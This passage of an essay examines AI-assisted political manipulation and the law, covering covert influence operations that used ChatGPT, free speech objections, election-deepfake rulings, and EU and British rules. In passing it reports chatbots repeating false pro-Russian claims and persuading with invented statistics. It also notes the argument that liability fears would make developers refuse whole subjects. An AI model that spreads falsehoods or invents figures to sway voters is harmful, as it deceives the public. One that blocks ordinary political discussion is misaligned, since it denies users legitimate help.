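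Other operators write for chatbots as well as people. In February 2024 Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed a network of websites, often called the Pravda network, that republishes pro-Russian claims in many languages. Few people read the sites, and some researchers suspect that their real audience is search engines and AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. A study published that August in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review found a rate of 5 percent across four chatbots. According to the study, the cause was a shortage of reliable sources on some subjects, and the network probably had not succeeded in shaping the models. NewsGuard's tests included leading questions, which may explain part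 of the difference. Whatever the true rate, someone who gets a claim from a chatbot may never learn which site it came from.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that operators still rely on ordinary websites and social media accounts, which they typically combine with AI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, although the same person also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations.

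### How far they reach

OpenAI rates influence operations from one to six on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company as an investigator. The scale measures how far a message spreads, from a single platform to news outlets, public figures and finally government policy, but not whether it changes anyone's mind.

| Operation and date of OpenAI's report | Origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
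|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | China | Cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Russia | Posts promoting the fake think tank | Low end of 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, October 2026 | Iran | Editing and pitching articles by invented journalists | 4 |
| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Russia | Internal reports to superiors | 5 |

According to OpenAI, most of the Tech and Tariffs posts drew little or no visible engagement. The Burke Institute's social media posts also got few views, though the operation ran Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. If there were a dozen such channels with 20,000 followers each and no shared followers, and their followers' views shifted as much as those of the people who used Kalla's covert chatbot, about 2,400 people across five countries would change their answer to a policy question.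 The true figure is probably much lower, since people who follow a pro-Russian channel tend to agree with it already.

The two operations with the highest ratings succeeded by getting into real news outlets. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Its AI-written social media comments attracted little engagement, Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports.

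Dark Clark ran a front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently believed they were doing honest research. Its operators also claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one event. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Polish news coverage of the school prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. It was the first operation that OpenAI had rated as high as five, although the school hoax that reached the politician relied on a letter that needed no AI.

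The operators' own reports can't be taken at face value, because operators sometimes claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with and asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could plausibly claim. The companies' figures are biased in a different way. Each company counts only the operations that used its model and got caught, so an operation that runs its own model and hides it well would be missing from all of the figures.

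### Whether a failed operation wrongs its target

As far as anyone can tell, most of these operations changed hardly anyone's mind. On Ohlin's account, they didn't violate self-determination, because no foreign will replaced a people's own. Rothkirch's account suggests the same conclusion, since voters who never saw the posts could still form their opinions independently. Dark Clark and probably the Burke Institute would meet Shrivastava's threshold for wrongdoing whatever they achieved, but a lone misleading post by an official would not.

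Fabre says that subversion looks wrong at first sight whether or not it succeeds, and there is good reason to agree. Suppose a foreign agent slips a forged ballot into the box, and officials find it and throw it away. The count is accurate, but he tried to vote in an election that wasn't his, and the voters can object to that as well as to the forgery. An influence operation that uses fake citizens is a similar attempt, even if nobody listens to them. The voters' complaint is weaker than if the operation had worked. It is a reason to expose the operation and penalise whoever ran it, but not to cancel the vote, as Romania's constitutional court did in 2024.

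Exposing a failed operation can also do harm. Another Chinese campaign in OpenAI's June reports, Data Center Bandwagon, claimed that AI data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely believe this, and HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026) notes that the public is roughly split on having data centres nearby. It also quotes the Chinese embassy's rejection of "groundless" attacks. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in how people see their opponents. But in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), it calls the debate legitimate and says it found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts. Anyone who uses the report to dismiss a resident worried about her bill as a Chinese mouthpiece ignores both points and denies her a fair hearing because of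 a campaign that probably never reached her.

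## The free speech objections

Defenders of free speech expect that people worried about manipulation will often ignore genuine speakers, as when neighbours wrongly take a resident for a foreign mouthpiece. They also have broader objections: some deny that mass manipulation wrongs a public at all, while others deny only that the state may forbid it.

Many wrongs are legal, so someone can hold the second position and still think manipulation is wrong. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. The case concerned Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and the justices who sided with him did not defend his lie.

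### More speech

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an opinion the authorities silence may be true or partly true, and that even a true belief turns into prejudice if nobody may contest it. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld long prison sentences for immigrants who had thrown leaflets from a New York building to protest American intervention in Russia. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in dissent that the best test of truth is a thought's power to win acceptance "in the competition of the market". Justice Louis Brandeis concluded in 1927 that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence".

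On this view, the people who wanted to keep the water company should have answered the firm. AI makes answering easier, and in experiments by Costello and colleagues a correction undid the damage.

But the marketplace of ideas works only if people can compare competing claims, and opponents can't answer a private message they never see. Brandeis's condition, that there be time to answer falsehood with more speech, also fails if the message arrives the night before the vote.

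This reply is weaker against large campaigns than it looks, because messages sent to many people leak. If one in 10,000 of the firm's recipients had shown the message to a journalist, 20 people would have done so, and opponents of the sale could have responded. The reply is stronger against an assistant that writes something different for everyone, but even then it is a better argument for letting auditors inspect the conversations than for banning them.

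The objection is to legal remedies, so it is compatible with the claim that manipulation at scale is wrong. Mill thought that suppressing facts and misrepresenting opponents were grave offences in a debate, but he wanted the law to stay out because people usually commit them in good faith. That reason doesn't apply to the firm, which knew that its messages were false.

### Who decides what is manipulative

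Even someone who thinks manipulation is a serious wrong may not trust any official to identify it. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that it is better to protect AI output as speech than to let the government decide what AI systems may say. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, warns that without such protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

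The first difficulty is defining manipulation. A Californian law on children's privacy restricts "dark patterns", which it defines as interfaces that subvert or impair users' autonomy, decision-making or choice. Many philosophers define manipulation in a similar way. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the law's limit on using dark patterns to collect children's data was too vague to enforce, according to CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction*.

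One way to avoid this problem is to write rules that don't require anyone to judge a message. A city could make every sender identify itself, or limit each sender to 10,000 automated private messages before a referendum. Under that limit, the firm would have changed about 100 votes instead of 2,000, and the sale would have failed by 800 votes.

Both rules are less neutral than they seem. The firm could set up 20 front companies, and officials would have to decide which of them were real. The limit would also hurt honest residents who can't afford television advertisements. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has rejected limits on campaign spending, reasoning that restricting the money restricts the speech. A limit on messages wouldn't apply to an assistant whose users start the conversations.

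Disclosure is easier to defend, but judges have objected to labels that change what a speaker is saying. Requirements to disclose how a system works may do better in court. California makes AI companies reveal what is in their training data, and a district court refused to suspend that law while xAI challenged it. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the refusal. But knowing what a model was trained on would do very little to help a voter judge whether it is misleading her.

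The objection that authorities can't be trusted to police political messages is strong against laws that ban manipulation by name and weaker against rules on identity or auditor access. It doesn't show that the firm did nothing wrong, because a resident can be sure that forging her neighbour's name was wrong without trusting a ministry to police such messages. The same distrust applies to AI developers, since they already decide what their assistants say about politics and voters can't remove them.

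### The listener's right to judge

In his first work on free speech, *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), T. M. Scanlon argued that a state has legitimate authority only if its citizens could accept it while still regarding themselves as autonomous. Autonomous people insist on deciding for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on. They would therefore never let the state restrict speech to protect them from false beliefs, or because the speech had convinced people that some harmful act was worth doing.

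If Scanlon was right, the false beliefs parents formed from the firm's messages and their resulting votes for the sale were real harms, but neither would have justified the city in stopping the messages.

However, defending the firm by appealing to listeners' judgment is odd, because its messages worked by giving listeners no fair chance to judge. Scanlon abandoned the theory in 1979, partly because it would rule out laws against deceptive advertising. He turned instead to people's interests as speakers, listeners and bystanders, including a listener's interest in a good environment for forming beliefs. That interest fits the shared-good reading of the water case well.

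The revised theory has two weaknesses as a reply. Somebody has to decide what a good environment is, which brings back the problem of trusting an authority. The theory also gives little reason to object to influence that people choose. A voter who knowingly asks a chatbot for the best one-sided case for a party is exercising her judgment, and a state that stopped her would override it.

American courts don't always put listeners first. A California law that took effect in 2025 barred employers from punishing workers who declined to attend meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions, but left employers free to hold the meetings. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s “Captive Audience” Meeting Ban on Hold* reports that the court kept the law suspended in 2026. Because the law depends on what the employer talks about, the judges applied strict scrutiny, under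 which a state must show that it is using the least restrictive means to achieve a compelling interest. The law would have protected Christiano's Employees.

Listener autonomy is therefore a strong reason not to hide arguments from people who want to hear them. It gives much less support to concealing a speaker's identity, and it doesn't show that deceiving a public is morally acceptable.

### When the facts are true

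The most direct objection to the moral claim starts from the finding that AI persuades best when it supplies information. On this view, if a chatbot changes a million minds by telling people relevant facts, it has treated them as reasoners, and nobody can complain just because it changed so many minds.

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, reply that giving reasons can also be morally wrong. On their definition, one person rationally persuades another if he brings her to adopt an attitude only by giving reasons for it, she adopts it because she recognises those reasons, and he intends all of this. They argue that some rational persuasion shares the features that make other kinds of influence wrong, such as inducing mistakes, treating people as less than equals, or lacking the standing to advise.

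In one of their examples, Daphne knows that a shop is unexpectedly closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it is normally open at this hour, that the opening hours posted in its window include the current time, and that nobody he has spoken to today mentioned a closure. Every statement is true, and each is normally evidence that the shop is open. The firm could have done the same by telling parents about a real contamination scare without mentioning that the city had fixed the cause.

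Mitchell and Douglas take another example from the philosopher Claudia Mills. A politician talks about jobs to conservative workers and gay rights to a gay and lesbian group, and never mentions to either what would lose him their votes. Mills thinks this is acceptable because nobody can cover every issue at every event. Mitchell and Douglas answer that he is choosing what will get him elected, not what matters most to each audience.

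Online, a persuader can also choose the audience to suit the message. Mitchell and Douglas cite a study of Facebook advertisements in the 2018 Texas midterms, in which those about abortion raised women's turnout by 1.86 percentage points in competitive districts, although digital advertisements overall had almost no effect. They add that weak evidence may be enough to keep a public confused. In a 2017 experiment, researchers told people that 97 percent of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change and also showed them a petition, with 31,000 signatures, against the idea. The combination had no net effect on people's estimates of the scientific consensus.

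Mitchell and Douglas claim only that such persuasion is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, and they don't say how serious that wrong is. Their worry about standing concerns intimate choices, such as whether to end a pregnancy, and hardly applies to elections, where strangers are entitled to argue with one another. If tailoring messages to audiences is wrong, so is much of ordinary campaigning. Their account also requires an intention, so it covers a campaign that instructs a chatbot but not a chatbot whose slant nobody chose.

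Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, shifts the blame from the persuader to the setting. Her example is someone looking online for a healthier diet who finds scientific studies on both sides and can't weigh them, so he may be persuaded by whichever side reaches him first. Blaming the setting extends the criticism to slants that nobody intended, but it also makes it harder to say who did wrong.

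The objection still succeeds against part of the moral claim. An assistant that gave every voter the same accurate and reasonably complete account of a referendum would manipulate nobody, even if it changed the result. But Mitchell and Douglas don't count a falsehood as a reason, so the objection fails for chatbots that persuade with invented statistics, as the more persuasive ones in the UK study tended to do more often.

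### Alarm as a weapon

Jacob Mchangama, a historian of free speech, uses "elite panic" to mean the fear that spreads among established authorities whenever a new medium lets more people speak. Governments have often described unwelcome opinion as the work of manipulators. Southern officials blamed the American civil rights movement on communists and "outside agitators", implying that Black citizens couldn't have reached their demands by themselves.

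Concern about falsehood can serve the same purpose. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free speech organisation FIRE, describes how an Alabama jury awarded a public official $500,000 over factual errors in a newspaper advertisement raising money for Martin Luther King's legal defence. The Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, reasoning that some errors are inevitable in free debate.

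People also tend to think the media influence others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison called the third-person effect in 1983. Someone who thinks the other side has been duped may therefore overestimate how many people were, and the belief gives them less reason to listen to that side. The small effects in Kalla's eight-week experiment give this objection some support.

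An accusation of manipulation can be true even though others have been false. Courts still convict forgers, although governments have dismissed genuine documents as forgeries. The history of false accusations does justify requiring accusers to identify a sender and a method, and not to rely on how unwelcome the opinion is. The firm's critics could meet that standard because a former employee described what it did.

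Even an accusation that meets this standard can lead people to dismiss honest speakers. That risk is a reason to word such reports cautiously, and sometimes not to publish one about an operation that nobody noticed, but it doesn't excuse the operation.

### Platform feeds as speech

American courts mostly ask whether the state may restrict something, which they can answer without deciding whether a public has been wronged. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media companies could moderate posts. Texas, for example, barred them from removing posts because of their viewpoint. The companies' trade group, NetChoice, sued, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws might cover.

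Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a company as a speaker, much like a newspaper editor, when the company selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards. A state can't override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of opinion. A law ordering X to make its algorithm politically neutral would therefore be hard to defend under the First Amendment.

The opinion left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do and applies no content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, doubted that an algorithm expresses anything when it simply shows people what they are expected to like. If courts adopt her view, a company that deliberately favours a party will have more constitutional protection than one whose software comes to favour that party because it is optimised for clicks. Under most accounts of manipulation,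 the deliberate company's conduct would be worse.

*Moody* also made it harder to challenge a whole law before it is enforced. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, reports that the court relied on this in March 2026 when it lifted most of an injunction against California's children's privacy law. The court had upheld another California law, on addictive social media, in September 2025. Johnson, who filed a brief supporting the privacy law, expects such rulings to help states that write their laws precisely. But both laws protect children, and courts may be less willing to let a state protect adult voters.

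### Election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts online as "Mr Reagan", released a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California passed two laws against deceptive election media that September, and Kohls challenged them. Judges have since ruled on similar laws in Hawaii and Montana.

| Law | Target | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms that fail to remove or label deceptive election media | August 2025: unenforceable against X and Rumble |
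| California AB 2839 | People who distribute such media in the 120 days before an election | August 2025: violates the First Amendment |
| Hawaii Act 191 | People who recklessly distribute such media without a disclaimer | January 2026: violates the First Amendment |
| Montana SB 25 | Deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election | September 2026: probably violates the First Amendment |

According to Particle's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*, the first ruling struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Mendez (2025), the judge in both Californian cases, did not decide the free speech claims.

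Judge Mendez reached the free speech questions nine days later in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections, but held that AB 2839 wasn't the least restrictive way to pursue it (*California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). In an earlier ruling he had recommended Brandeis's remedy of counter-speech, along with fact-checking. He also said that deepfakes arguably endanger elections but that the problem "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

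The Hawaiian ruling relies on distrust of officials. The law required only a risk of harm, not actual harm, and Fox News' *Babylon Bee touts legal win* quotes Judge Shanlyn Park's worry that this left enforcement to an agency's "value judgments and biases". She also rejected disclaimers as an option, agreeing with the plaintiffs that they would alter the message of the satire, according to The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law*.

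Montana's case involved campaign mailers that depicted candidates holding pride flags. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that Judge Susan Watters ruled against enforcement partly because the law exempts satire and parody. If legislators remove such an exemption to avoid treating speech differently according to its content, the law will also cover jokes.

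As of late 2026, the rulings against these laws do not necessarily protect everyone. The AB 2839 judgment protects the plaintiffs, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by Kohls's lawyers. Watters's order is preliminary and also covers only the people who sued, because the Supreme Court has limited district judges' power to block a law for everyone. Other Montanans who sent similar mailers before the midterms could still have faced enforcement.

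None of these laws would have applied to the water firm, which sent text messages under neighbours' names but did not fake anyone's voice or image. The rulings don't settle whether a state may punish that kind of impersonation, which involves neither satire nor opinion.

### Does a chatbot speak?

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, which claimed First Amendment protection. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that the defendants compared their chatbots to video game characters and people on social media, because courts protect interactions with both.

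In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, as WUFT (2025) reports. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. The argument from listeners' rights did better than the claim that the chatbot's words were themselves protected, which roughly fits Scanlon's early theory.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised the ruling as mistaken. After the parties settled, Judge Conway dismissed the case in January 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. No higher court reviewed her ruling, and it doesn't bind other judges.

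The question recurs in other lawsuits. FIRE cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Its favourite precedent involves two people who needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms that an encyclopedia had described as safe. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, reasoning that fear of lawsuits would stop people from sharing ideas. FIRE argues that the danger is greater for AI, since a developer can't check every sentence in advance and would block whole subjects to be safe. If elections became one of those subjects, refusals to discuss them could tilt a result, as in the example of the Reds and the Blues.

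However, a newspaper that prints an error chose to print that sentence, while nobody at an AI developer has read what its chatbot tells a particular user. Defamation suits may test that difference first. In July 2026, Google failed to end a case that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck brought over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck can sue because the statements were about him. If a chatbot lies to a city's residents about their water, none of them can sue for defamation.

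People bereaved by a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University say that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a chatbot isn't liable for criminal use of factual information. Scanlon's 1972 theory of free expression would not have settled this in OpenAI's favour, because it protected giving people reasons to act and treated giving them the means as a separate matter. By late November 2026 OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended claims, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

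## How election and platform law treats collective injury

It is hard for any resident in the water company case to sue, because they all suffered the same injury, the loss of an honest referendum, whereas the families suing OpenAI over the Florida shooting can name the people they lost. Legislators and courts protect electorates by other means. The laws differ in whom they treat as the victim, what somebody has to prove, and what happens to the result or the culprit.

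### Grievances that everyone shares

A federal court in the United States will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. Since *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), that has meant a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Courts reject complaints that she shares equally with the rest of the public, which lawyers call generalised grievances.

In *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), Wisconsin Democrats complained that Republicans had drawn the state's electoral districts to keep themselves in power. The Supreme Court held that a voter may challenge the boundaries of her own district but has no individual legal claim about the makeup of the whole legislature. That leaves little room in federal court for the shared-good reading of the water case, which lets every resident complain about the corrupted vote. The 2,000 people whose votes the firm changed have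 injuries of their own, but they would struggle to prove they were among the 2,000 or to put a monetary value on a changed vote.

The rule sensibly keeps courts from taking over disputes that elections are meant to settle. Without it, anyone who disliked a policy could ask a judge to overturn it. But manipulation damages elections themselves, so voting is a poor remedy for its victims.

The Court has allowed some suits over shared injuries. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998) it let voters sue for information about a lobbying group's finances because Congress had given voters a right to it, even though millions of others lacked the same information. In January 2026 it let a congressman challenge Illinois's rules on late-arriving ballots because candidates have their own interest in a lawful count. Under *Akins*, a legislature could help the residents by giving them a right to know who sends them political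 messages.

State courts and election boards follow their own rules, and some can order a new vote. North Carolina's election board did so in 2019 after an operative working for a Republican congressional candidate tampered with absentee ballots, but that case did not concern what voters believed.

### Foreign money and imitated voices

Public authorities can act without showing that any particular voter was injured. US law bars foreign citizens, apart from permanent residents, from spending money to influence American elections. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York, challenged the ban because he wanted to donate to candidates and hand out flyers for Barack Obama in Central Park. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), three federal judges upheld it. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that a political community may exclude foreign citizens from its democratic self-government.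 The Supreme Court affirmed the next year without an opinion.

This is as close as American law comes to the collective reading. The protected interest belongs to the political community, and the government doesn't have to show that the foreign speaker deceived anyone or changed a vote. The ban covered Bluman's flyers even though they would have been about as harmless as the water minister's newspaper article.

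But the ban misses much of what people object to in foreign manipulation. The judges read it as covering support for or opposition to particular candidates, but not general advocacy on issues. In 2021 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) concluded that it doesn't apply to state ballot initiatives either. If the water referendum took place in an American city, the neighbouring government could probably pay for advertisements without breaking this law, though several states have since passed their own bans. When prosecutors charged Russians in 2018 over the 2016 social media campaign, the main charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the FEC and other agencies, so the legal victim was the government. In 2020 prosecutors dropped the case against the one company that contested the charges.

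More than half of American states regulate AI in campaign messages. Most of these laws require a label or forbid deceptive imitations of candidates close to an election, and courts have blocked several of them on free speech grounds. Minnesota lets public prosecutors, injured candidates and the people depicted ask for an injunction. California's AB 2839 would also have let people who received the deceptive content sue.

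These laws can be an odd fit for the offence, as with the New Hampshire robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind it, $6 million for disguising where the calls came from. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, after his lawyer argued that the primary wasn't a real election because the national party hadn't approved it.

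### British petitions and prosecutions

British law lets voters challenge an election on everyone's behalf. In 2015 four voters in Tower Hamlets, a London borough, persuaded a judge to void the re-election of the mayor, Lutfur Rahman. The judge found bribery, false votes and false statements about Rahman's main opponent, among other offences, and barred Rahman from office for five years. Rahman won the post again in 2022.

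The petitioners did not have to show that Rahman had harmed them personally. An election is void if the winning candidate or his agents commit certain offences. Widespread offences also void it if they may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result. These offences are long established in law, which makes the remedy safer but poorly suited to a campaign by chatbot or a fake online consensus.

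The National Security Act 2023 created a broader offence of foreign interference, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Prosecutors must normally show that someone acted for or meant to benefit a foreign power, used a prohibited method, and intended to interfere with, for example, how people take part in politics. The methods include coercion and misrepresentation, and a true statement can count as misrepresentation if its presentation is misleading. The offence would cover the neighbouring government's false messages, and might also cover Mitchell and Douglas's selective truths if a foreign power sent them. The attempt is an offence even if it fails. A British firm that sent the same messages for profit would not commit this offence.

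### Europe's duties on platforms

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look, at least once a year, for systemic risks arising from their design or use. These include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires the platforms and search engines to reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend steps for elections, such as clearly labelling AI-generated content and having dedicated teams who know the country.

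The Act comes close to treating a whole public as the victim. A regulator must show that a company handled a foreseeable risk badly, but not that any voter was deceived or that the company intended harm. X could therefore breach the Act even if its algorithm affected users' politics by accident. But because the duty concerns a company's precautions, a breach doesn't overturn the election result, and voters don't receive the money from any fine. Users can claim compensation only for their own losses.

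The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024, after the Romanian election described below. The case covers TikTok's recommender system, its handling of political advertising, and whether it took account of Romania's language and circumstances (Gândul, *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*). The Commission was still collecting evidence in January 2026 (Romania Insider, *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections*, 2026). It was still investigating in October, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the aim was a result that "reflects the choice of the citizens, and only the citizens" (quoted in Dumitrescu, *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*).

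Other cases have moved faster. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, according to Digi24's *Comisia Europeană*. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to data. Outsiders need such archives and data to detect manipulation. But the fine didn't depend on any effect on an election, and a poor archive is easier to prove than a feed's effect on a country's debate.

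The Digital Services Act (DSA) relies first on platforms to assess themselves. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive improvement in the reports that platforms published in November 2025. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* calls the Act's record in Romania, Germany and Poland sobering. The Act lets a regulator complain on the public's behalf, but it has not yet led to a decision on an election.

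### The AI Act and political advertising

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban applies when all of the following are true:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
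- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or group.

The law mentions groups and doesn't require an intention to cause harm, and its preamble says that harm may build up over time, all of which suits mass manipulation. The third condition, however, requires knowing what people would have decided without the manipulation. The fourth is harder still, because the preamble stresses harm to health and finances, and it isn't clear that losing an honest vote is significant harm by itself. If an AI had written the water firm's messages, a regulator might have to rely on the rise in residents' bills. It would then have no case if the sale turned out to benefit residents, even though the firm had deceived them just as much. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever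 is higher. Regulators don't seem to have used the ban against a political campaign yet.

The Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if their purpose is to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, unless they only help to organise a campaign behind the scenes. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A campaign's persuasive texting bot would presumably qualify, but an assistant such as ChatGPT, which isn't built to sway votes, would probably not, even if its recommendations changed more votes. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had taken effect and delayed them. For election systems, they will now start in December 2027, after France's presidential election that April.

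The most powerful general-purpose models are already subject to a broader rule. Developers can meet their duties under the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four risks: "harmful manipulation", weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. The definition of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations, especially where people can't reasonably detect it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its own safety framework three months before the code was published, and later signed the code.

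The code treats a model's capacity to manipulate a population as a danger before anyone uses it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the underlying duties, but the developer runs most of the tests and decides how much risk is acceptable. There is evidence that persuasion depends more on a model's training and prompting than on its size, so the code could miss small models that are just as manipulative as those it covers.

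The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which took effect in October 2025, requires every political advertisement to say who paid for it and which vote it concerns. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people supplied and agreed to have used for that purpose. In the three months before a vote, companies may not sell political advertising to sponsors from outside the EU. The water firm would have broken the rules by hiding its name, so no one would have had to decide whether its messages were manipulative. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU instead of complying. This may push campaigns towards unpaid influencers and fake accounts, which are harder to trace.

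### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian nationalist without a party, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94 percent, over two million votes. Polls had not predicted his win. Elena Lasconi finished second, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, and qualified for the run-off scheduled for 8 December.

Romanian intelligence notes described a TikTok campaign in which about 25,000 accounts had become active shortly before the vote. One user had allegedly given $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu, although Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing. Paid influencers had described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters then supplied Georgescu's name. The notes also mentioned over 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems, but nobody showed that these had altered the count.

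The Constitutional Court first ordered a recount, then confirmed the result on 2 December. President Klaus Iohannis declassified the notes on 4 December. Two days later, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision unprecedented in European constitutional history and deeply concerning.

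According to Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025), the Romanian judges found that one candidate's campaign had misused platforms' algorithms to promote him aggressively, that his material lacked the labels required for electoral advertising, and that his declaration of zero spending contradicted the notes. They concluded that voters had been unable to express their will freely and that the other candidates had lost their equal chance, and they also appealed to national sovereignty. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) adds that, in the judges' view, voters have a right to accurate information and to protection from unlawful and disproportionate influence.

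So the court recognised a shared injury of the kind that *Gill* excluded. Its account of that injury is less satisfactory, because unlabelled videos and undeclared money are breaches of election rules, while the claim that voters' will was distorted is about what happened in their minds.

### The disputed evidence

Ciolacu, who had just missed the run-off, said Russia's interference had "blatantly distorted" the result, as quoted in Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart*. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the notes contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference and no credible link between Georgescu and Russia. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the payments for the influencer campaign to the National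 Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The party said others had distorted its campaign. If that is right, somebody hijacked a rival's advertising, and that part of the scheme is little evidence about Russia's role.

Later evidence supports the existence of a covert network. Romania Insider reports that TikTok found 27,217 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR in comments. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Sega, Romania's presidency said in an October 2025 analysis that a network created in 2022 and 2023 had posted more than 2.1 million comments, and alleged links to Russia.

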